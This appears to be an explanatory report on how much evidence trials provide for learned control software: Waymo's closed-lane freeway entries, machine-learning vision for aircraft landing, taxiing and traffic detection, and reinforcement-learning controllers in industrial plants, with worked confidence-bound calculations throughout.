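Waymo has responded that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. This is relevant because the cars can still detect and avoid objects inside a lane they should not have entered. Hogan doesn't think the traffic-break incident would have ended too badly, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions.

But eleven incidents are too few to establish this. Even if 24% of such entries led to a collision, there would be a 5% chance of eleven in a row without one. If the 13 entries from April and May also ended without a collision, including them lowers the 24% to about 12%. The true rate may be much lower.

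As with near misses, the outcome of these entries also depends on what is in the lane. The DMV's spokesman, whom Rivers quotes, referred to zones where "construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". A worker may step out from behind a parked truck too late for any car at freeway speed to avoid them, however good its sensors.

Human drivers enter closed lanes too. As with the school buses, a fair comparison would need the number of encounters for both Waymos and human drivers. Waymo gave neither number in its statements about the halt, so nobody can tell whether freeway workers are safer or in more danger when riders switch from a Waymo to their own cars.

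### Evidence for reopening

The DMV's order has no end date, according to Freedom Bunker. The number of closures the cars pass is a better test of a fix than their mileage, but even a count that seems large can be weak evidence.

Suppose the fleet met 500 closures a night in October, an invented figure. Eight entries in 37 nights would then be one for every 2,300 closures. As calculated earlier, 3,000 clean closures are enough to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, but the software that entered those eight lanes would have a 27% chance of passing that many without a mistake. Waymo would need about 69,000 clean closures to show with 95% confidence that a new version is ten times better. Fifty test cars with specialists aboard, each passing four closures a night, would take almost a year to collect them. Several cars would also pass the same cones, so the evidence would be weaker than that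 from 69,000 independent closures.

Reopening on a small scale doesn't solve this. If Waymo returned to one city with 50 closures a night, it would get through the first month without a failure about half the time even if the new software were no better than the old. A month without failures is a reasonable condition for taking the next step, but it can't be the main reason to believe the fix works.

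Waymo could learn more quickly by measuring its two layers of protection separately: the list of known closures and the software's recognition of cones. Specialists already driving the freeways can record every closure they meet, and engineers can check how many were on the list beforehand. A few hundred closures would be enough to tell whether the list includes half of them or nearly all. This check doesn't require sending an empty car near a work zone, and Waymo could have done it before relying on narrower limits in November. Engineers can also measure how far ahead the software recognises each line of cones. Multiplying the two failure rates would probably understate how often both layers fail together, because hastily set closures are likely to defeat both.

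Shadow mode works well for part of this problem, because human drivers pass closures constantly and a planned path that crosses a line of cones clearly differs from the human's. But people often leave a closing lane early. If the software would have stayed until the last moment, with a truck beside it, the human's early merge keeps that situation out of the log. In that kind of situation, software that puts avoiding the truck ahead of avoiding the cones would steer into the closed lane. Waymo therefore needs closed-loop tests, on a test track or in simulation, in which the software chooses when to merge and other drivers sometimes don't make room. Engineers can build variations of all 24 entries this way and check that the new version stays out of the closed lane in each.

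Some tests should start with the car already inside the closure. The June remedy was supposed to make a car slow down there, and a track test with dummies and parked equipment would show how soon it slows and where it stops. Traffic breaks need a separate test with patrol cars, because a car can learn to stay out of coned-off lanes without learning to stay behind an officer weaving across the road.

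Waymo and the DMV could also agree in advance on which failures would suspend driverless freeway service again. If any entry into a closed lane suspended the service in every city, it would have stopped in October, after the first of the eight incidents. This rule would sometimes stop a service that is safer than human drivers, so the DMV might later relax it to allow a set number of entries per thousand closures encountered. Waymo would then have to report how many closures its cars encounter, which California's rules don't specifically require.

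## Flight-testing machine-learning vision for landing, taxiing and traffic detection

Aircraft developers test learned vision in much the same order as driverless-car companies, but a pilot stays at the controls for almost all of the testing. A neural network usually uses camera images to estimate the position of the runway, its centreline or another aircraft, and conventional software turns the estimate into steering or a display for the pilot. This is easier to test than a network that steers directly, because engineers can compare each estimate with a measured position.

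### From recorded video to the autopilot

A campaign usually begins with cameras recording while pilots fly ordinary approaches. People mark the runway in the images, and engineers train the network on some of the images and score it on the rest. Next, the network runs live in the aircraft and displays its output while a pilot flies. This is shadow mode if the pilot ignores the display, and advice if the pilot uses it. Finally, engineers connect the output to the autopilot, which makes the test closed-loop.

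Engineers score the vision system's estimates against a reference. GPS gives the aircraft's position almost anywhere. Near the ground, the instrument landing system (ILS) is a stricter reference because it sends radio beams along the correct approach path. Airliners already land automatically with ILS, but only a limited number of runways support this (AIN, 2019). That shortage is a main reason for developing vision, but it also means the best reference is missing at many of the runways where vision would be most useful. For detecting other aircraft, the usual reference is the position their transponders broadcast.

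### Airbus's automatic landings

Airbus launched its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL) in June 2018 and tested automatic take-off before taxiing and landing, according to Airbus (2020). AIN's *Airbus Demonstrates Autonomous Flight with ATTOL Project* (2020) identifies the aircraft as an A350-1000 airliner. The project used neural networks to find the runway because hand-written rules for recognising one fail too easily outside controlled settings, as Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains.

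Airbus' ATTOL project made more than 500 flights, about 450 of which only collected video, according to *ATTOL Project Completion* (2020). Six flights tested automatic operation, with five take-offs and landings each, for a total of 30 automatic landings. Airbus called the project a success but published no figures in that announcement for accuracy, failures or pilot interventions. Even if all 30 landings were perfect, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about one landing in ten.

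The campaign showed that an airliner can land by camera, which Airbus says was a first. Airbus presented it as a demonstration, and it could not establish how often such landings would go wrong.

### Runway guidance over Florida

Far more detail has been published about a much smaller campaign. Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, worked with the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), on a system that guides light aircraft to a runway. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system's design and flight tests.

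One network finds the runway in the camera image. A second network takes a small crop around it and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape, such as the angle between its edges. Ordinary geometry converts these numbers into the aircraft's position. This calculation requires the runway's true width from a database, because a narrow runway nearby looks the same as a wide one further away. A filter then smooths the position estimates from image to image.

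The operating limits covered approaches between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, at angles between 2.5 and 8 degrees. Visibility had to exceed 4 kilometres, and the sun had to be more than 5 degrees above the horizon.

On 31 March 2021 a pilot flew a Cessna 182 with the system aboard while FAA staff watched its output on a tablet. Two flights made 18 approaches, and each then landed at the airport it had started from. Daedalean had trained the networks on images of some of the runways, but not of those at Vero Beach.

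On the first approach, the system found the runway 1.9 nautical miles out, and its guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS path most of the way. GPS was a coarse reference. Balduzzi and colleagues assume it was accurate to 10 metres, or nearly 0.4 degrees at the near end of the approach. The system also used GPS to help select the runway, although one aim of the project was to find out whether vision could serve as a backup when GPS fails.

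The tests deliberately included sharp turns, glare and fading light, and they exposed several failures.

| What happened | Cause | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| It lost the runway in sharp turns | The computer could search for runways only every 1.4 seconds | Found it again within seconds |
| It failed to settle on the right runway at Vero Beach on two approaches | A parallel runway came into view first | Detected its own high uncertainty and gave no guidance |
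| It tracked a river while cruising | Two bridges looked like the ends of a runway | Dropped the track after a short time |
| It underestimated distance and height | The runway width in the database was slightly wrong | Gave slightly wrong guidance |
| It tracked something outside the runway on two approaches | The check for unfamiliar images was switched off | Gave wrong guidance |
| It did not find the runway at the last landing | Low light, well outside the operating limits | Gave no guidance, although the pilots could see the runway |

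Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. That is a fair summary for a prototype, but the two approaches with wrong guidance matter more than the others, because a pilot notices when a display goes blank, whereas wrong guidance can look normal. Two such cases in 18 approaches are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 35%. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the later version of the software easily recognises both situations, but its developers had already seen them.

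The seriousness of wrong guidance also depends on who is flying. Balduzzi and colleagues rate wrong guidance given to a pilot without a warning as *major*, because the pilot can look out of the window and correct the approach. They rate the same failure as *catastrophic* when the guidance goes to the autopilot of an aircraft with no pilot, because the aircraft may fly into the ground. Connecting the output to an autopilot therefore requires far stronger evidence, even if the network is unchanged.

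### A million images and one missing runway

Daedalean trained and checked the second network with more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports and 30,000 artificial ones. It held back some approaches and some whole runways to check how well the network handled new scenes. In one set of results, the typical error in locating the start of the runway was 1.6 pixels for images resembling the training data and 17.3 pixels for the held-back runways, a difference that testing only on images from familiar airports would have missed.

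Balduzzi and colleagues also calculated that a test with a million images could limit the network's average error very tightly, with high confidence. Collecting the images would take 46 hours of flying at six images a second, and 20 people would need about six weeks to mark the runways. However, successive images show almost the same scene, and the errors persisted for about three seconds, or 18 images, so the million images would be equivalent to roughly 55,000 independent ones. At 90 seconds per approach, they would come from only about 1,850 approaches. Even if none of those approaches contained a dangerous error, the upper limit on the rate of such errors would be about one in 600 approaches.

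The calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the curve fitted worst for the largest errors, which are the most likely to cause a crash. They also left one runway out of the calculation because the network's errors there were consistently biased, probably for lack of training data. Leaving it out made the mathematics manageable, but the network might be similarly biased at an unfamiliar airport.

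### The plane's own shadow

Boeing's experimental system TaxiNet keeps an aircraft on a runway's centreline as it taxis. A camera on the right wing feeds a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Networks of this kind are too large to check by inspection. The network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), which does the same job on an uncrewed aircraft, has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

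In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they had to look for weaknesses without knowing where the gaps in the training data were. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position, and let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds in each run. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there.

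In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2% of the time and left the runway in 9.1%. Many runs had harsh starts, up to 8 metres off the line and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. But when the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true position, the controller succeeded in every case that had failed, so the network's errors caused all the failures.

TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off where another runway crossed, because the crossing hid the centreline and edge markings. On clear afternoons, its performance fluctuated for no apparent reason. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. Tyre marks, which they had expected to matter, had a negligible effect.

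A taxi test on a clear late morning, away from the crossing, would have revealed almost none of this, even if a crew repeated it for weeks and collected a good record. Clouds made performance worse at 8 a.m. and better at 2 p.m., so even comparing clear and cloudy days could mislead a crew that always started at the same hour.

Fremont and colleagues then trained a new network on the same number of images, spread evenly over the conditions. It met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%. Its performance no longer depended on the time of day, but it still failed at the crossing. Changing the mix of images fixed much of the problem, but these results come from a simulator, and real shadows and worn paint may differ from simulated ones.

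The steering rule explains why a steady error is so harmful. *SAVER* (2024) gives one such rule for TaxiNet:

*steering angle = −0.74 × p − 0.44 × θ*

Here p is the distance from the centreline in metres and θ is the heading error in degrees. The aircraft settles where the rule commands no steering. If the network always reads p as 1.5 metres too large, the aircraft settles 1.5 metres off the line, on the side where p is negative, and the controller does not correct it. A constant error of 2.5 degrees in reading θ has the same effect, because 0.44 × 2.5 / 0.74 is about 1.5. Offline scoring by the average size of the error would rate this network the same as one whose 1.5-metre errors alternate between left and right. The aircraft would largely smooth out alternating errors, but a steady one would hold it at Boeing's limit.

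Later work has tried to cover all the images a camera might produce, not only those in a test. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) tries to prove that the controller will keep the aircraft on the runway and guide it towards the centre. It replaces the camera with a generative model, a network that produces artificial runway images. The proof covers only the images this model can produce, so a model trained without images of the aircraft's shadow could miss the same conditions as a morning taxi test. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) also treats the camera and network as the hardest parts to model, because light, weather and camera faults vary the images so much.

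*SAVER* estimates probabilities by sampling instead. Its aircraft started 5 metres off the line with a heading error of 10 degrees and had 100 metres to recover. With random noise added to every pixel, the method could not confirm a 90% chance that the aircraft would end up within a metre of the line. Such noise is easy to analyse but less realistic than shadows and hidden markings.

### Detecting other aircraft

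Daedalean also worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on two projects, known as CoDANN, about assurance for neural networks. The first, from 2019 to 2020, used runway guidance as its example. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a camera system that detects other aircraft.

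The projects' main result was a development process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. CoDANN adds steps for data and training in the middle, which turns the V into a W. Engineers must score the trained network on test data not used in its development, then check it again on the flight computer, because adapting a network to different hardware can change its behavior. Finally, someone must independently check that the data met the requirements and that no test data leaked into training.

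The Florida project followed this process but omitted the separate test set, partly because of cost. Its accuracy figures come from images that engineers used to check the network during development, so they may overstate the network's accuracy.

Traffic detection is harder to test than landing because the target moves and may come from any direction. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each close at about 123 metres per second. FAA guidance allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and avoid it, so the software would have to raise the alarm at least 1.5 kilometres away. A test team can stage such encounters with a second aircraft that records its own GPS position. If the software detected the other aircraft in all of 300 independent encounters, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 1% at 95% confidence. The team would learn little about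 false alarms from staged encounters, so it has to count them over many hours of ordinary flying.

Transponder data lets the team score unplanned encounters too, but only with aircraft that carry a working transponder. Daedalean advertises that its system can detect drones and birds, which usually have none. If the software misses a drone and no transponder reports it, the log contains no disagreement. The reference data is weakest for traffic that other equipment can't detect, where a camera would help most. People can mark these objects in the video afterwards, though they may miss the same small dots as the network.

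Daedalean says PilotEye, an avionics product from Avidyne that uses this technology, is "poised to be" the first certified machine-learning application for a safety-critical use in civil aviation. This is a developer's forecast, and certification would be stronger evidence because a regulator would have had to accept the product's safety argument.

### Widening the limits on a fighter

Military testers have gone further and let learned software fly the aircraft. The US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA used the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, to test learned controllers in simulated dogfights. The flights began in December 2022. The testers started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones, and in September 2023 the software flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA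 announced in 2024 that the programme had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots aboard could take over, but DARPA said they had not needed to during the dogfights. The testers widened the limits after each successful step, as in envelope expansion. But even 21 flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in eight, and the early flights tested software that later changed considerably. The safety pilots and the checks before each flight were therefore the main justification for each step.

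### An operating domain for the network

EASA applies the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) to the learned component, and engineers derive that domain from the aircraft system's operating conditions. "Daylight and good visibility" may be enough for a pilot, but a network needs limits on the images it receives. The sample requirements for Daedalean's network specify ranges of brightness, contrast and sharpness in which it must identify a runway. A pilot can't read these values off an instrument, but software can calculate them for every image and withhold guidance when they fall outside the range.

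A second check looks for images that differ from the training data in ways nobody listed. Daedalean tested such a check on runway-free images that its runway detector had wrongly selected in flight. At the chosen threshold, the check had a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 96.4%, so it still made a few mistakes in every hundred images. The test also included mainly one kind of unfamiliar image.

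EASA's concept also differs from the road version in specifying how often each condition occurs. Training and test data should be complete, meaning they cover the whole domain, and representative, meaning they match how often its conditions occur. If 5% of landings take place in low sun but only 0.5% of the images show it, the data could be complete without being representative, and the average error would barely reflect performance in low sun. Daedalean divided its range of aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes and found images in about 700. The empty boxes were mostly positions that would be dangerous to fly, so simulation has to fill them. The data also had too little bad weather and too few desert backgrounds.

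Making a dataset more complete can make it less representative. To teach the network a rare condition, engineers should include more examples of it than an aircraft would normally meet, as Fremont and colleagues did when they began to retrain TaxiNet for the runway crossing. To estimate a failure rate, they need a separate test set in which each condition appears as often as it does in operation.

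EASA published its first guidance for machine learning that assists people in April 2021, and later extended it to systems that work alongside a human. In November 2025 it built on that guidance by opening a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI in aviation. The proposed rules address assistance and human-machine teamwork, so they suit a display that highlights a runway much better than an aircraft that lands without a human in charge. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

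Industry is writing a standard in parallel. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, merged their AI committees in 2019, and the joint committee has more than 500 members. In April 2021 it published a statement of the problems machine learning raises for existing aviation standards, and it has since been drafting a process standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). Until regulators accept such a standard, developers have to agree with them on what evidence is enough for each project.

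### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators require lower rates for failures with worse consequences. The table combines the usual targets for airliners with the severity ratings that Balduzzi and colleagues gave to failures of runway guidance. The last column is for a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity | Example | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence | Time for 1,000 airliners |
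|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | A pilot gets wrong guidance with no warning | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | An aircraft with no pilot loses guidance and nothing detects it | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | An aircraft with no pilot follows wrong guidance and nothing detects it | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

If each of ATTOL's 500 flights had lasted two hours, with the vision system running throughout and never failing, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 3 per 1,000 hours, three million times the catastrophic target. Only six of the flights actually tested automatic operation. The two flights in Florida lasted about three and a quarter hours in total. Targets for the simplest light aircraft are less strict, at about one catastrophic failure per million hours, but showing that a system meets them would still take three million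 failure-free hours.

Flight tests can't close such a gap, so approval has to rest mainly on the development process, as it does for conventional flight software, which is why EASA and Daedalean put so much work into the W-shaped process. Following that process makes errors less likely, but nobody yet has a good way to convert compliance into a failure rate for a neural network.

Developers can also add a monitor so that the network itself doesn't have to be as reliable. Balduzzi and colleagues say that an aircraft with no pilot would need an independent monitor to cross-check the guidance against other sensors. Suppose the network gives wrong guidance once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such error in 100,000. If the two fail independently, undetected wrong guidance occurs once in a billion hours. Engineers could realistically support the first figure with 30,000 failure-free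 flight hours and the second with 300,000 simulated errors that the monitor caught.

The weak point is the assumption that the network and its monitor fail independently. If one in a hundred of the network's errors has a cause that also misleads the monitor, undetected wrong guidance occurs once in a million hours, a thousand times too often. The monitor's figure may also no longer hold after the network is updated, as Terrosi and colleagues found with their simulated car. A wrong runway width in the database was a plausible shared cause in the Florida flights, because a monitor that used the same database to check the distance could have accepted the same wrong answer.

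## Moving from advice to control in industrial plants

An industrial plant can usually switch from a learned controller back to the one it used before, whereas a driverless car that can't continue has to find somewhere to stop. In a typical plant, simple feedback controllers hold each temperature, pressure or liquid level at a target called the *setpoint*. Operators or hand-written rules choose the setpoints, and learned software usually takes over only that choice. Separate safety devices, such as *interlocks* that stop a pump from starting in the wrong conditions, stay in place.

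Developers usually introduce learned software in four stages. The software first predicts how the plant will behave, then advises the operators, then sets values itself within narrow bounds for trial periods, and finally runs continuously with the old controller on standby.

### Predicting and advising

At the prediction stage, engineers compare the software's forecasts with later sensor readings. Software can forecast accurately and still be useless for control, as Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) found in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, using records from a building's cooling plant. The old controller had kept many settings almost constant, so a network could predict energy use from the weather and the building's demand while ignoring the settings. But a controller has to compare the effects of different settings, so the researchers tested whether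 the forecast moved in the right direction, by about the right amount, when they changed one setting. They made this their main test for deploying a new model. The problem is probably common, since *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to actual energy savings.

BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that a pilot system at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, predicted five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms. To judge the system, operators would also need to know how many events it missed and how many of its warnings were false.

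At the advice stage, engineers can measure how often operators follow a recommendation and what happens when they do. Google did this with data-centre cooling in 2016. DeepMind, its AI company, trained neural networks on past sensor data to predict energy use, and others to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could rule out advice that would break operating limits. DeepMind switched the recommendations on and off in a live data centre and reported that cooling used 40% less energy with them on. Managers decided whether to follow the advice, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that a 2018 paper criticised the 40% figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

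The German chemical company Evonik is at the advice stage. Its operators began using a dashboard of recommendations for one distillation process in late 2024, and daily steam use then fell by 6% on average, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. This is a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the raw material or the weather may explain part of the fall. Evonik is also developing a way to send the results straight to the plant's control system.

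### How operators' choices bias the record

Advice is a better test than shadow mode because operators have to decide whether to act on it, and they object when it looks wrong. They may know things no sensor records, such as that a pump rattles at a certain speed. When they follow the advice, the log also records how the plant responded. Shadow mode cannot provide this data because the controller's outputs never reach the plant.

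The drawback of the advisory stage is that operators act only on advice they like. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and operators follow 800, two of which push a temperature past its limit. Ten of the 200 they refused would have done the same. The recorded failure rate is 0.25%, but under direct control it would be 1.2%, nearly five times as high. Operators may also refuse the unfamiliar settings that would save the most energy, so the record can understate the benefit as well as the danger.

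Operators sometimes decline advice they don't disagree with because carrying it out is impractical. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested could change 12 settings every five minutes, or 3,456 values a day, and no operator would type in all of them. Google's operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. People are also slower than software. Staff at a Japanese chemical plant said a person cannot operate two valves at once but the software can, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The advice stage therefore tests a slower version of the controller that acts only some of the time.

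Developers can reduce the bias by logging every refusal with a reason and examining the rejected recommendations. They can also offer advice on randomly chosen days and compare all of those days with the rest, including days when operators didn't follow the advice. That gives a fair estimate of the value of the advice, but it doesn't show how the software would behave if it carried out every recommendation.

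### Trials against the old controller

Once the software sets values itself, engineers can measure the energy or material saved compared with the old controller, breaches of operating limits, and how often the old controller had to take back control. Google moved to direct control of data centre cooling in 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes software that chooses new settings every five minutes and discards any it has low confidence in. It checks the rest against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks them again. Operators can return to the old rules at any time, and the system does so automatically if it breaks a safety limit.

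Google chose to limit the software to a narrower range than it might have used, which reduced the energy savings. The improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Because the comparison is with the past, other changes at the data centres could account for some of the gain.

Luo and colleagues used a stronger comparison at two commercial cooling plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other serving a site with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each, the learned controller and the existing rules ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the existing rules before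 the trial, so the savings at an ordinary building might be larger.

This design measures energy savings well but can hide other effects. If the learned controller wore out a pump by switching it too often, the old rules would run the same worn pump the next day, and the comparison would show no difference. The two discarded hours are also when a rough handover would cause problems, so a safety review should examine those hours separately.

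The plant switched back to the old rules if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted settings. Luo's group had to write down 83 limits, which the building managers had never needed to state so precisely, and some of them conflicted. Several times, engineers found that the old rules were using settings the learned controller was not allowed to choose, and they relaxed the limits. The learned controller stayed within the limits on measured conditions about as often as the old rules did.

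Zhan et al. (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report cooling energy savings of 14% to 21% over 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, with no breach of safety or operating limits.

A recent trial at a research factory in Darmstadt went less well. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe a learned controller for a heating network with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and heat storage. They compared it with the factory's hand-written rules over 90 days in simulation and three days in the real plant.

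| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of the heat and power units, hours | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

In simulation the learned controller cut costs by 18%, but in the real plant it cost slightly more than the rules and let the temperature fall much further below its target. The cost difference could be due to chance, because three days is short and the two real runs started from different conditions. Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger temperature shortfall. Lademann and colleagues had adjusted their simulator to match real data, and its energy totals were within about 6% of the real ones over a two-day check. Evidently,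 a simulator can pass such a check and still predict a new controller's performance poorly.

The learned controller also kept switching the heat storage between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may not accept behaviour so different from the rules. In an advice trial, operators might have rejected much of the controller's advice, so the temperature problem might not have appeared until the software took control.

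### From a 35-day run to permanent use

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, took a distillation column in Yokkaichi through all four stages. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had adjusted two of its valves by hand because conventional automation couldn't compensate for changes in the weather.

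The software first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then checked its choices against past data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Next, operators entered the software's valve positions into the control system by hand. The software then controlled the valves directly for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and the product met shipping standards.

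Some operators still had doubts after the advice stage. During the 35 days, several phoned a colleague to ask if they could stop the software, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. A developer should count these calls as evidence, along with actual interventions.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and the plant's owner formally adopted the software in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable control for almost a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C, and steam use 40% lower than under manual control. Plant staff have since described the software's reliability as 100%. But by the rule of three, 840 hours without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as one every 12 days, and a whole year without a failure is compatible with a rate as high as one every four months.

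Yokogawa also said that the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. It later reported that a new version, refined with data from the trial, started in April 2022. Both statements may be true, but if so, most of the year's record comes from the new version and isn't good evidence that the original could cope with the modified plant.

Other plants have also gone beyond trials. At a refinery in Kawasaki, software from the Japanese company Preferred Networks has run a crude oil distillation unit continuously since January 2024, adjusting 13 valves at once. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World’s First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) claims greater stability and efficiency than manual control but does not quantify either improvement.

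In 2025 the Saudi oil company Aramco gave Yokogawa's software control of the unit that removes acid gases at its Fadhili gas plant. Engineers trained the software on a simulator and then introduced it one section at a time, leaving the plant's interlocks intact, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. Early results showed 10% to 15% lower use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% lower use of power. A detailed evaluation was still under way, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025).

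### What the trials could miss

Suppose a plant has a serious upset, such as a sudden loss of cooling water, once every two years on average. The table shows the chance that each trial would have included one.

| Trial | Time under learned control | Chance of including the upset |
|---|---|---|
| Lademann and colleagues, heating network | 3 days | 0.4% |
| Yokogawa, first continuous run | 35 days | 5% |
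| Luo and colleagues, each building | About 45 days | 6% |
| Zhan et al., data centre | Up to 83 days | 11% |
| Yokogawa, first year | About 365 days | 39% |

Even the year-long figure may be too generous, because if operators switch the software off whenever something goes wrong, its record will contain few upsets however long it runs. Switching it off is acceptable as an operating limit, provided the operators are always present and keep enough practice to run the process by hand.

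Seasons are easier to cover, but many trials are too short to include them all. Yokogawa's first run was entirely in winter. Luo's group ran its trials between warmer and cooler seasons, and expected similar results all year because the weather had varied. But savings were smaller when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because the equipment was already running near full capacity, so the average saving over a hot summer could be lower than 9% or 13%.

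A controller that learns to compensate for a sensor error can cause a fault when the error is corrected. In one building, the sensor in a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main water pipe. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still keep the main pipe at its limit of 45°F. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F until the software adjusted. Luo's model retrained every day, but after a month one day's data made up only about 3% of the total, so the adjustment could be slow. The fallback to the old rules would probably contain this fault, because the main sensor would show that the water was above the limit, but it would not help if the main sensor had drifted.

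Equipment also changes: chillers lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and mineral scale build up, then recover at once when cleaned. A three-month trial may miss both the worst of the decline and the cleaning. Lademann and colleagues note that new components, or even a new electricity tariff, may require engineers to update the simulator and retrain the controller. These updates weaken the trial's record as evidence, much as a software update weakens a car's driving record.

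### No public record of failures

Much of what outsiders know about driverless car failures comes from crash reports and recall filings that regulators require. Industrial plants have no comparable public reporting for learned controllers. A plant may have to report an explosion or a toxic leak to the authorities, but if operators switch off a learned controller because it let a column drift, the public will probably never hear about it. The lack of known failures is therefore weak evidence that there have been none.

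The published successes are also a selective sample. Suppose 20 plants try a learned controller and five abandon it after problems. If only the other 15 announce their results, an outsider sees 15 successes and no failures, and calculates a 95% upper limit of 18% on the failure rate, although the true rate was 25%.

Announcements can also be vague. In January 2026 the petrochemical company Borouge announced a successful test of autonomous operation at its plant in Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports the "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, which is a projection, not a measured saving. The clearest account of a learned controller doing worse than the old one comes from the Darmstadt research factory, where the researchers were not selling the controller.

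Vendors could publish how often each plant returned to its old controller, for how long, and why. Control systems routinely log such changes, so collecting the numbers should take little work. A record of two returns in a year, with their causes, would be better evidence of safety than a figure for steam savings alone.
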